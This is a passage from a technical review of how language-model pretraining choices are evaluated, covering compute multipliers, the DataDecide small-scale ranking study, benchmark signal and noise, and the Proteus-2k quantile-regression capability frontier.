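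Microsoft AI describes a case in which near-copies may have reversed a ranking. It compared two data mixes that differed only in how they weighted their sources, one rich in science and maths and the other about half code. At 5 billion active parameters, the model trained on the science-heavy mix had the lower loss on held-out science text. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led early, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead, even on science.

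The team attributed this to two science sources with more near-duplicates and less variety than the others. These two sources made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mix and 0.3 per cent of the other mix. The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, since the team does not report a run without those sources.

### Decisions made with the ladder

In one experiment, Reflection AI compared classifiers that score web pages for quality. The team sorted the same English web text with each classifier, repeated the higher-scoring pages more often on the same schedule, and trained a ladder on each resulting dataset. On web text, its own classifier had an average multiplier of 1.35 over a widely used open classifier from the DCLM project. As a control, the team also measured loss on code and science text, where it expected little difference because only the English web data had changed.

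In a second experiment, the team tested how much of the web text to keep. They divided it into twenty quality levels with equal numbers of tokens and trained on only the best few, repeating them as needed to fill the run. The smallest models did best with the top three levels, and the largest models in the test did best with the top six. The final run would be much larger than any of these, so the team kept the top nine.

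The team chose nine levels by extrapolating a trend, although no model in the test did best with that many. Testing only the smallest size would have led the team to keep 15 per cent of the text instead of 45 per cent. Within the nine levels, repeating the better pages more often gave about 10 per cent higher compute efficiency than sampling all pages equally.

The answer can also depend on whether the multiplier measures FLOPs or training time. Microsoft AI's design alternates expert layers with ordinary ones. The company compared it with a design that has experts in every layer plus one expert that every token uses. The alternative had a multiplier of 1.03 in FLOPs, which would count as a tie under a 5 per cent threshold. Its multiplier was only 0.82 in training time on the company's own system, so Microsoft kept the alternating design.

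### Beam on the frontier

The rule 6ND puts Beam's pretraining compute at

6 × 23.4×10⁹ × 23.8×10¹² ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOPs

Attention adds at most about 5 per cent, because five of every six layers attend only to the previous 512 tokens. Mid-training on another 950 billion tokens would add 4 per cent.

Reflection AI plots Beam, its ladder of smaller models, and several open base models on a chart of validation loss against training compute. It measures loss in bits per byte on code and web text that it collected itself. Reflection AI reports that Beam's loss matched the prediction from the smaller models, and that Beam lies on the frontier among the comparable open models shown.

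The match with the prediction is good evidence that the recipe kept working at full size, but an important miss can be hard to see on a chart that spans four orders of magnitude. On the example curve, the loss is 0.20 above its floor at the final budget, and a miss of 0.01 there would be equivalent to about 41 per cent of compute.

The model that used the least compute in a comparison is on the frontier whatever its loss, and Beam may be that model. Reflection AI's benchmark tables compare Beam with three base models that have between 42 billion and 55 billion active parameters. Even the smallest would have used more compute than Beam if it trained on more than 13.3 trillion tokens. The company's other statement, that Beam "matched or outperformed" the comparable models, is therefore more informative, because it would mean that Beam dominates any of them that used more compute.

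Beam's long training run, by contrast, counts against it on this chart. Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as close to compute-optimal for its own mixture-of-experts models. If that range also holds for Beam, the overtraining correction used earlier for dense models suggests that Beam used 1.3 to 1.6 times the compute needed to reach its loss. Competing models may also have been overtrained, so this estimate does not show how much better Beam's recipe is than theirs.

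### Validation text chosen by the developer

Loss on private text avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, such as answer formats and leaked questions. But the developer chooses the text, and that choice can favour the developer's model even when no validation document appears in the training data.

Reflection AI guarded against direct leaks by breaking each validation sample into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and removing any training document that contained at least 30 per cent of them. Rivals had no such filter for these samples, so if any of the text is public, they may have trained on it, which would favour them.

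However, the validation set may favour Beam, because a model predicts text better when it has trained on a lot of text of the same kind, laid out in the same way. Reflection AI extracted its web pages with its own software, which keeps formulas and code that other tools often damage. If it prepared the validation pages with the same software, Beam had already trained on text in that format. Code and English web text also make up 70 per cent of Beam's training data, and other languages only 5 per cent, so Beam might have ranked lower on a multilingual validation set.

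The ladder can strengthen this effect. A team that keeps the changes that lower loss on its validation sets will gradually fit its recipe to those sets, which its rivals have had no chance to do. Part of the gain from the classifier with a multiplier of 1.35 could come from choosing pages that look like the validation pages.

Even a slight resemblance could matter, because on the first example curve an advantage of 0.02 bits per byte, about 3 per cent of the loss, would give a multiplier of 1.6.

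Beam's benchmark results are consistent with such an advantage, but there is another possible explanation. On public tests of common sense and knowledge, the base model is roughly level with its three rivals. It scores 90.3 on HellaSwag, against 89.8 to 90.5 for the rivals, and 72.6 on MMLU-Pro, against 68.5 to 79.1. On the company's own benchmarks, it leads all three in every area. Reflection AI considers these private tests more trustworthy because no model can have trained on them. But the private tests also concentrate on skills that Beam's developers emphasised, such as editing code and using a terminal, and Beam has a large lead on public maths and coding tests too. Contamination of the public tests and a favourable choice of private ones would both make Beam's lead larger on the private tests than on the public ones, and these results aren't enough to distinguish the two effects.

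A developer's model can lose on the developer's own validation sets. Microsoft AI compared base models on four private sets, one taken from its internal training software and the others commissioned from vendors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters as Microsoft's model, beat it on all four. On maths, for example, DeepSeek scored 0.3788 bits per byte to Microsoft's 0.3844. Microsoft left out sets drawn from public sources that it had removed from its own training data, saying it could not compare models reliably on them. Rivals could have trained on those sources, which would have put Microsoft at a disadvantage.

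A multiplier depends heavily on the text it is measured on. When Microsoft AI increased the number of experts per layer from 256 to 1,024, the multiplier reached 1.41 on general-knowledge text but only 1.13 on multilingual text. The difference is larger in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, where the AI developer Magic compares its own recipe with several open base models by their loss on text that it held out. Magic calculates a multiplier of 15 over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on maths problems and 35 on another of its validation sets. Both figures compare the same recipe with the same model, so the choice of text alone more than doubles the multiplier.

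## DataDecide: whether several small scales predict better than one

Reflection AI compared recipes at several tiers of its ladder before accepting a change. A curve fitted through several tiers can also forecast which recipe will do better at a size nobody has trained yet. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested such forecasts on 25 collections of training text and found that, for the same compute, none was better at picking the winner than ranking the collections at one small size.

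### 25 corpora and 300 decisions

The Allen Institute for AI team used well-known corpora such as C4, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, along with variants that drop a source, mix two corpora or filter web pages more strictly. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. To save compute, they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest.

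A corpus's target score is the average score of its 1-billion-parameter models over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the small models' results correctly predict which corpus has the higher target score, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

Ranking the corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at the target scale for about 80 per cent of pairs. By the 6ND rule, a 150-million-parameter run takes 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOPs and a target run takes 7.1×10²⁰, so the small comparison uses about 2 per cent of the compute. Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute.

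Unfinished runs predicted as well as finished runs that had used the same compute. An unfinished run has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point, as the Chinchilla experiments showed. But all 25 corpora share this error, so it probably cancels out when they are ranked.

### Eight ways to extrapolate

The forecasts work in two steps. The first fits the finished models for one corpus with a curve of the same form as Beam's, whose three constants include a floor E. It predicts L, the loss on a benchmark's answers. The second step converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

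accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight variants, each on many sets of three or more model sizes. The table gives the average error for six of the variants when all the smaller models are used to predict a benchmark score at the target size.

| Variant | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Three constants in the first step, plus an anchor point and no early checkpoints | 2.6 |
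| Three constants in the first step | 3.1 |
| Two constants (no floor E) | 3.2 |
| Separate terms for N and D, in a single step | 17.4 |
| Three constants, in a single step from compute to accuracy | 42.3 |
| Separate terms for N and D, in two steps | 65.4 |

The variants with separate terms for N and D had little chance of predicting better here. DataDecide trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so N and D always rose together and a fit could not separate their effects.

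Even the best variants only matched single-size ranking at equal compute. An error of 3 points wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same for every corpus, but errors that differ between corpora can easily change the order. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026), a re-analysis of the released data, reports that the best and worst of the 25 corpora are only 7.6 points apart on the target average.

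### How a forecast magnifies noise

To illustrate the problem, suppose we have three training runs on each of two corpora. For each corpus, we fit a straight line to performance against log compute and extend it to forecast a run with 100 times the compute of the largest.

| Corpus | Score at 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Score at 10¹⁸ | Score at 10¹⁹ | Forecast at 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
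| B | 38.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| B, with its smallest run one point lower | 37.5 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 56.8 |

Suppose that the seed noise in each run has a standard deviation of one point. (In DataDecide, it reached two points at the target size on most benchmarks for some corpora.) If B's smallest run scores one point lower, B overtakes A in the forecast, because the lower first result makes B's line steeper, and the steeper slope adds more over the next hundredfold increase in compute than the lower result takes away. A ranking at 10¹⁹ FLOPs puts A first in both cases.

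With a straight line fitted by least squares, the forecast is 1.83 times the largest run's score plus 0.33 times the middle one's, minus 1.17 times the smallest one's. If the three runs have independent errors, the forecast is 2.2 times as noisy as a single run. At 10²³ FLOPs, a forecast would be 3.6 times as noisy. Curves with more constants than a straight line usually give even noisier forecasts.

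Spreading the budget over several sizes also has a drawback, though a smaller one. In DataDecide, training every size up to 150 million parameters takes 1.6 times the compute of the 150-million run alone. That compute could instead train a single model about 27 per cent larger.

### When the curves cross

Ranking at one size assumes the order will stay the same, so it fails when one corpus overtakes another between the small runs and the target. The next table gives the chance of choosing the better corpus in the invented example, assuming normally distributed seed noise and scores that follow straight lines.

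| Better corpus's true lead at 10¹⁹ | True lead at 10²¹ | Ranking at 10¹⁹ is right | Extrapolation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | 92% | 74% |
| 1 point | 2 points | 76% | 74% |
| none | 2 points | 50% | 74% |
| 1 point behind | 2 points | 24% | 74% |

Extrapolation is the better method here when the lead at the smaller budget is less than about 45 per cent of the final lead. Its advantage is largest when the curves cross, because running more seeds would then only produce the wrong ranking more consistently.

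Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80 per cent figure that few corpora truly change rank between the small model sizes and the target size. They found that the measured curves often cross, but had difficulty telling true crossings from noise.

Repeated data is one likely cause of true crossings, and it is why Beam's developers kept more web text as their models grew. *InfoLaw* includes repetition and text quality in its scaling law. The law was fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and still predicted loss well up to 7 billion, while an ordinary power law predicted too low a loss at high compute. It is meant for choosing a different data mix for each training budget, which a ranking at one size cannot do.

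A predicted crossing can also result solely from how the curves are fitted. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared Transformers that normalise their internal numbers before each block's calculation (pre-norm) with ones that do so afterwards (post-norm). It fitted curves at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was ahead throughout this range. The curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared one value.

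A long forecast therefore depends mostly on the irreducible loss, which small runs estimate poorly. In the same study, independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes gave curves that agreed near the data but implied very different irreducible losses. The study recommends using a few widely spaced sizes rather than many close together, and comparing designs mainly near the measured points.

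Another kind of extrapolation predicts the rest of a single run from its early part. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on DataDecide's training histories to predict how benchmark scores would develop. After seeing the first 20 per cent of two runs, the network picked the one with the better final score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true final loss. A learned curve can therefore beat a fixed formula, but the baselines do not include ranking the runs by their latest scores, the simple method that the formulas failed to beat in DataDecide.

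### Small models and their settings

DataDecide set the learning rate and batch size according to model size and used the same values for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can determine which corpus looks better. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave better loss and benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version gave better results on both at a slightly higher rate.

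Developers tune a large run's hyperparameters to the data they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues want to find the corpus that does best after tuning. Tuning every small run would take too much compute, so they train the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. At that rate, the change in validation loss depends almost entirely on whether training on the corpus moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the validation text would. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can reverse the ranking of corpora.

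Across 23 corpora, the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95. A correlation of 0.95 would put roughly 90 per cent of corpus pairs in the right order if the losses were normally distributed. The result is not directly comparable with DataDecide's 80 per cent, because it concerns loss on the Pile, not benchmark scores. Like Beam's ladder, the method may favour text that resembles the validation set.

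*Small-Scale Experiments* measured how much harder small models are to tune. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9 per cent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1 per cent did at 134 million. A 95 per cent chance of at least one such result therefore takes 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. With 4 tries at each size, no scaling law was visible, and fitting an accurate one took 256. Poor tuning may therefore cause some of the scatter that makes extrapolation from tiny models unreliable. Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to comparing model designs on fixed data, because two models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities.

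### Which benchmarks predict best

The 80 per cent figure is for an average of ten benchmarks, and results on individual benchmarks vary widely. ARC Easy ranked the corpora consistently with 100,000 times less compute than a target run, and MMLU also needed little compute. HellaSwag needed much more. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gave rankings little better than guessing until the models were as large as the target.

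A small model can improve at a task without getting more answers right. If the probability it gives the correct answer rises from 5 to 10 per cent while a wrong answer stays at 40, its accuracy does not change. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the small models by the average probability of the correct answer, while still ranking the target-size models by accuracy. With this measure, 0.01 per cent of the target compute, or about one run of a 10-million-parameter model, was enough for decision accuracy to pass 80 per cent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

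The probability of the correct answer loses its advantage as a predictor in larger models. When their compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, ordinary accuracy tended to predict better. This probability partly measures how familiar a model is with the kind of text in the benchmark, whereas accuracy also depends on giving the wrong answers less probability.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from short answers to full solutions. They run a model over expert-written solutions and record measures at each token, such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token was among its top choices. On DataDecide's corpora, their best measure matched the decision accuracy of ordinary benchmark scores with roughly 10,000 times less compute. They built 80 such measures, so a developer would need a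 reliable way to choose one before seeing the target results.

### Signal, noise and three remedies

*Signal and Noise* gives a simple test of whether a benchmark is useful for such decisions:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score

noise = standard deviation over one run's last few checkpoints ÷ mean score

Signal is measured across a group of models trained with similar compute, such as the 25 DataDecide models of one size. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. ARC-Challenge scores differ widely between models, for example, but a single 1-billion-parameter model's score varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints.

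The paper tests three remedies. The first is to keep only the parts of a benchmark with the highest ratios. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, despite leaving fewer questions. The low-ratio subjects may contain more faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

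The second remedy is to average the scores of a run's last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy by 2.4 points for the average score across 30 benchmarks, but usually by less than one point for a single benchmark.

The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer. These are some of the results for predicting the ranking at 1 billion parameters from 150 million:

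| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

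The ratio is only a rough guide, since HellaSwag gained 21 points from a small rise in it and PIQA gained nothing from a doubling. The paper defines decision accuracy with the same measure at both sizes, so the 90 per cent for Minerva MATH shows only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict which corpus would lead to more correct maths answers, their small models did little better than guessing, whichever measure they used.

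### Scores that follow no simple curve

Extrapolation also needs scores to improve in a regular way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 benchmarks from Gadre and colleagues' study of overtraining. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

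This irregularity affects forecasts more than rankings. If every corpus's score dips at the same model size, a fitted curve will mispredict the scores at the target size, but the order of the corpora can stay the same.

A benchmark's trend can also depend on the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's models but improved smoothly in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but it did show one over Gadre's wider range. A benchmark that seems useless over a small range of model scales may therefore become informative when that range is extended.

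### From 300 pairs to one corpus

Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, but a developer usually trains on one corpus. A ranking that put the worst corpus first and the other 24 in perfect order would still get 276 of the 300 pairs right, or 92 per cent. Viola found that no small size in DataDecide exceeded 89 per cent. At nine of the 13 smaller sizes, training on the top-ranked corpus would have given a result more than one point worse than training on the best one. (At one of the 13, the released 750-million-parameter models stop at about 41 per cent of their planned tokens.) Viola suggests using a low-compute test to make a shortlist and then testing those candidates directly, which here would mean training them at a larger size.

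The main limit of all these comparisons is that their target models are small. Beam's pretraining took about 4,700 times the compute of a DataDecide target run, and the ranking of Microsoft AI's two data mixes reversed only about halfway through runs of 20 trillion tokens. *Signal and Noise* forecasts scores for a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for one training recipe, so it cannot test a choice between corpora at that size. DataDecide also used only one ratio of tokens to parameters.

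Repeating the target stage with 7-billion-parameter models, at the same token-to-parameter ratio and with one seed per corpus, would take about 7×10²³ FLOPs, a little over a fifth of Beam's pretraining compute.

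## Proteus-2k: a frontier estimated from thousands of public models

DataDecide's target models were small because the researchers had to train every one. Public leaderboards list scores for thousands of existing models, some built with about 14,000 times the compute of a DataDecide target run. Many developers built these models without a common plan, so finding a frontier among them requires statistics. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used these models' scores to estimate the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute.

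### Post-trained scores against pretraining compute

Most of the data comes from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open models on six benchmarks until March 2025. These were BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MATH Level 5. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition maths. The leaderboard lists 4,576 models, and the base model's size and token count are available for 3,663 of them.

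Zhang and colleagues then ran the same tests on about 2,450 more models and released the results as Proteus-2k. Some were older models missing from the leaderboard, and others came out between its closure and the end of 2025. Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists 565 models in the subset of base models new to the leaderboard.

The frontiers in earlier sections compare base models. Here the vertical axis is a model's score after post-training, while the horizontal axis is still the pretraining compute of its base model, estimated as 6ND. Every model fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B therefore has the same horizontal position. The horizontal axis excludes the compute used for post-training and for any larger model that generated the fine-tuning data.

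### Why the best points make a poor frontier

A frontier of undominated models, like the earlier one through hand-picked models such as OLMo 2, depends on the best score at each budget. With many models, that score is usually too high, because it tends to reflect luck as well as ability.

Suppose that a group of equally good models would each get 50 per cent of all possible questions right, and that they take a test of 625 questions. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score depends on the size of the group:

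| Equally good models | Expected best score | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 56.5 | 3.2 |

This distorts comparisons mainly because some budgets have more models than others. In the data up to June 2024, 167 models build on Llama 3 8B and only 26 on Llama 3 70B. With the noise in the example, luck would add about 5.4 points to the best score in the first group and 4.0 to the best in the second, so the chart would understate the benefit of the larger model's extra compute by 1.4 points. The frontier would also rise whenever people uploaded more fine-tuned models, even if none of them was better.

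A single extreme result can distort the frontier even more. A model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard and 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36 and 8 per cent. A frontier drawn through the best points would show this 1-billion-parameter model beating almost every larger one on BIG-Bench Hard. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the cause, but they note that several developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated spike can come from leaked questions or from fitting a model to the benchmark.

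### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the 0.98-quantile, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. Unlike the expected maximum, this quantile does not rise just because the group includes more models, and one outlier barely changes the estimate.

Finding a quantile among models with identical compute only requires sorting them. Quantile regression extends the idea to a curve across all budgets. It chooses the curve with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for each model depends on u, its score minus the height of the curve:

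penalty = 0.98 × u if the model is above the curve

penalty = 0.02 × |u| if the model is below it

This is the pinball loss. A model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

The curve settles at the 0.98-quantile because each point of error adds 0.98 to the penalty for a model above the curve and 0.02 for a model below it. Suppose 100 models have the same compute. If five are above the curve, raising it by one point reduces the total penalty by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and increases it by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the curve should rise. If only one is above, raising the curve reduces the penalty by 0.98 and increases it by 1.98, so the curve should fall. With two above, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96. Ordinary least squares penalises errors equally in both directions, so it would put the curve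 through the middle of the group.

The pinball loss has a sharp corner at u = 0, which is awkward for fitting software. Zhang and colleagues round it off, with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50:

ℓ(u) = (1/κ) × ln(1 + e^(κu)) − (1 − τ) × u

The curve itself is S-shaped. With z as the base-10 logarithm of compute, its height is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

The curve's floor is y₀, its ceiling is y₀ + L, and β sets how steeply it rises between them. The constant a shifts the curve left or right. The fit requires β ≥ 0, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

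A flexible rising spline predicted about as well as the S-shaped curve. When the researchers fitted each curve to data from one period and tested it on the next, the pinball loss was 0.00492 for the spline and 0.00493 for the S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curve came slightly closer to having the intended share of models below it.

### A boundary higher than its label

Coding agents have since checked this work as part of Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which tests the main claims of papers from a machine-learning conference. One agent rewrote the fitting program from the published equations and applied it to the released scores. It ran no language models, so it checked the calculations but not the scores themselves. Its *Executive summary* reports that the main results held up.

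In the same summary, about 99.4 per cent of the models are on or below the fitted curve, although the target was 98 per cent. The rounded corner probably explains the difference. With κ = 50, a model two points below the curve counts as about a quarter of a model above it, so the curve rises until all these fractions add up to 2 per cent of the models. The effect should be largest on benchmarks where scores are bunched together. In a check with κ = 200, which makes the corner sharper, at least one published score moved by 3.3 points.

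If scores are normally distributed, a line with 99.4 per cent of models below it is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, as high as the expected best score among 100 models. The method still has an advantage over joining the best points, because the line's height above the average doesn't grow with the number of models, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck. Even an exact 0.98-quantile would be 4.1 points too high for the equally good models in the example.

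### Scores at 10²⁴ FLOPs

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a budget between those used to train Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. The agent's page on these results, *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, reproduces all six scores to within 0.05 points and adds a curve fitted to the median model.

| Benchmark | Boundary (%) | Median model (%) | Gap (points) |
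|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8 | 53.8 | 29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0 | 55.1 | 15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 40.8 | 15 |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9 | 20.6 | 33 |
| MuSR | 53.5 | 42.0 | 12 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 31.5 | 11 |

The gaps show how much scores can vary between models with the same pretraining compute. Two such models can easily be 30 points apart on maths, but the gap is much smaller on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level that a developer can expect to reach "with high probability" using current methods. This overstates the odds, since only about 2 per cent of models exceed a true 0.98-quantile. A developer whose models were typical of the leaderboard would need 35 independent attempts for an even chance of exceeding it. A well-run laboratory should do better than the average uploader, but the data do not show by how much. Few models on the leaderboard used 10²⁴ FLOPs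 or more, so estimates at that scale are less certain than at smaller budgets.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Official base models with more pretraining compute often score lower than those with less. The best post-trained scores rise with compute much more consistently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of extra pretraining appears more reliably in a model's performance after post-training than in the base model's scores.

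The comparison favours the post-trained models, because a base model contributes one score while its fine-tuned versions may contribute hundreds, and taking the top scores hides many failures. Still, the finding agrees with the earlier comparison of OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which OLMo led before instruction tuning and Llama led after it.

Base models score fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training can teach a model to follow instructions or write out a solution, but it adds much less of the knowledge that MMLU-Pro requires. A frontier of base models is therefore a better guide to how post-trained models will perform on MMLU-Pro than on the other two benchmarks.

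### Later models and the rise in maths

A boundary is useful for planning only if it also holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. Their measure, coverage error, is the share of models on or below the boundary minus the intended 98 per cent. A negative error means that more than 2 per cent of the later models were above the boundary.

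The agent recalculated these errors in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*, and the table shows them converted into the share of models above the boundary. Each figure is an average over the three comparisons.

| Benchmark | Above the boundary, period used for fitting | Above the boundary, next period |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.3% | 0.8% |
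| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| IFEval | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the boundary stable on the first four tasks, where the share of later models above it stayed under 2 per cent. This test is lenient because the boundary started too high. On all four tasks, later models exceeded it two to four times as often as the models used to fit it. The numbers are small, so the boundary may have risen slightly or not at all. Each comparison also extends only about three months ahead.

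Proteus-2k extends the test to models released up to the end of 2025, including new families such as Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. Nearly all of them scored below the boundaries estimated from the leaderboard. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute.

IFEval's high average comes almost entirely from the first comparison, in which 8.7 per cent of later models were above the boundary. By the third comparison, the share had fallen to 0.1 per cent. On MATH Level 5, the share was above 2 per cent in every comparison. The excess on both benchmarks disappeared when the agent randomly shuffled the models between periods, so the excess reflects a change over time.

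Zhang and colleagues divided the models in the last comparison into eight ranges of compute, and the rise in maths was concentrated in two of them. Between 2.9×10²³ and 3.7×10²³ FLOPs, 17.5 per cent of the later models were above the old boundary, and between 1.6×10²⁴ and 3.5×10²⁴ FLOPs, 9 per cent were. In each of the other six ranges, the share was below 2 per cent. Such narrow bands suggest that a few base models with strong maths skills, and the many versions fine-tuned from them, caused much of the rise that quarter.

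Another fit uses model size and release date instead of compute, and includes the newer models. In this fit, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on MATH Level 5 rises from 3 per cent at the earliest date in the data to 94 per cent at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, it rises only from 15 to 52 per cent. The maths figure of 53.9 per cent at 10²⁴ FLOPs comes from models released by March 2025, so it was probably well out of date by the end of that year.

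Leaked test questions could also raise the maths boundary. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks in a different benchmark, AIME 2025, whose questions became public in February 2025. Among 90 models, they checked whether those released after that date scored higher on AIME 2025 than earlier models with similar scores on another maths test, MATH-500. The later models did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

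That result is compatible with a large effect. When the agent artificially increased the later models' advantage by 0.8 on the log-odds scale, the test gave an estimate of 1.38, which implies about 0.58 without the increase. An advantage of that size would raise a score from 50 to 64 per cent. The test also cannot detect leaks from MATH-500 itself, which was public before any of the models were released. It therefore does not settle why scores on MATH Level 5 rose.

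### A boundary from a fifth of the evaluation budget

Testing thousands of models takes a lot of computing, and the S-shaped curve has only four constants to estimate. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller set of models that would give nearly the same boundary. They assume that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and choose models as follows:

1. Make a rough first estimate of the curve.
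2. For a model at log compute z, calculate j(z), a list of how much the height of the curve would change with a small change in each of its four constants.
3. For any proposed set of models, add up the products j(z)j(z)ᵀ to get a matrix M. The uncertainty in the boundary at another point x is then roughly proportional to j(x)ᵀM⁻¹j(x).
4. Add models one at a time, choosing those that most reduce the average uncertainty for their cost. A bonus for covering every range of compute keeps the method from choosing only small models.

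After the first estimate, the method needs only each model's size and compute, so it can choose models before anyone tests them. Errors on the following period fell quickly as the budget grew, then levelled off between 20 and 50 per cent of the full budget. For GPQA and MuSR, they had nearly levelled off at 5 per cent.

*A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers* measured how far these boundaries were from those fitted to all the data. It also used the same budgets on randomly chosen models.

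| Share of the evaluation budget | Average distance, chosen models (points) | Average distance, random models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A fifth of the budget recovered the boundary to within about 2 points on average, although the error on MATH Level 5 was 4.4 points. But random selection did at least as well, and it reached the same average accuracy with half that budget. The random figures average only three draws per case, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A fifth of the budget seems to be enough because the curve is simple, and the selection method made no clear contribution.

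The boundary is hard to estimate from a small sample because it depends mostly on the few models near the top. In a sample of 200, only about four models lie above the true 0.98-quantile, and they cannot be identified in advance from size and compute.

### Thousands of models, far fewer base models

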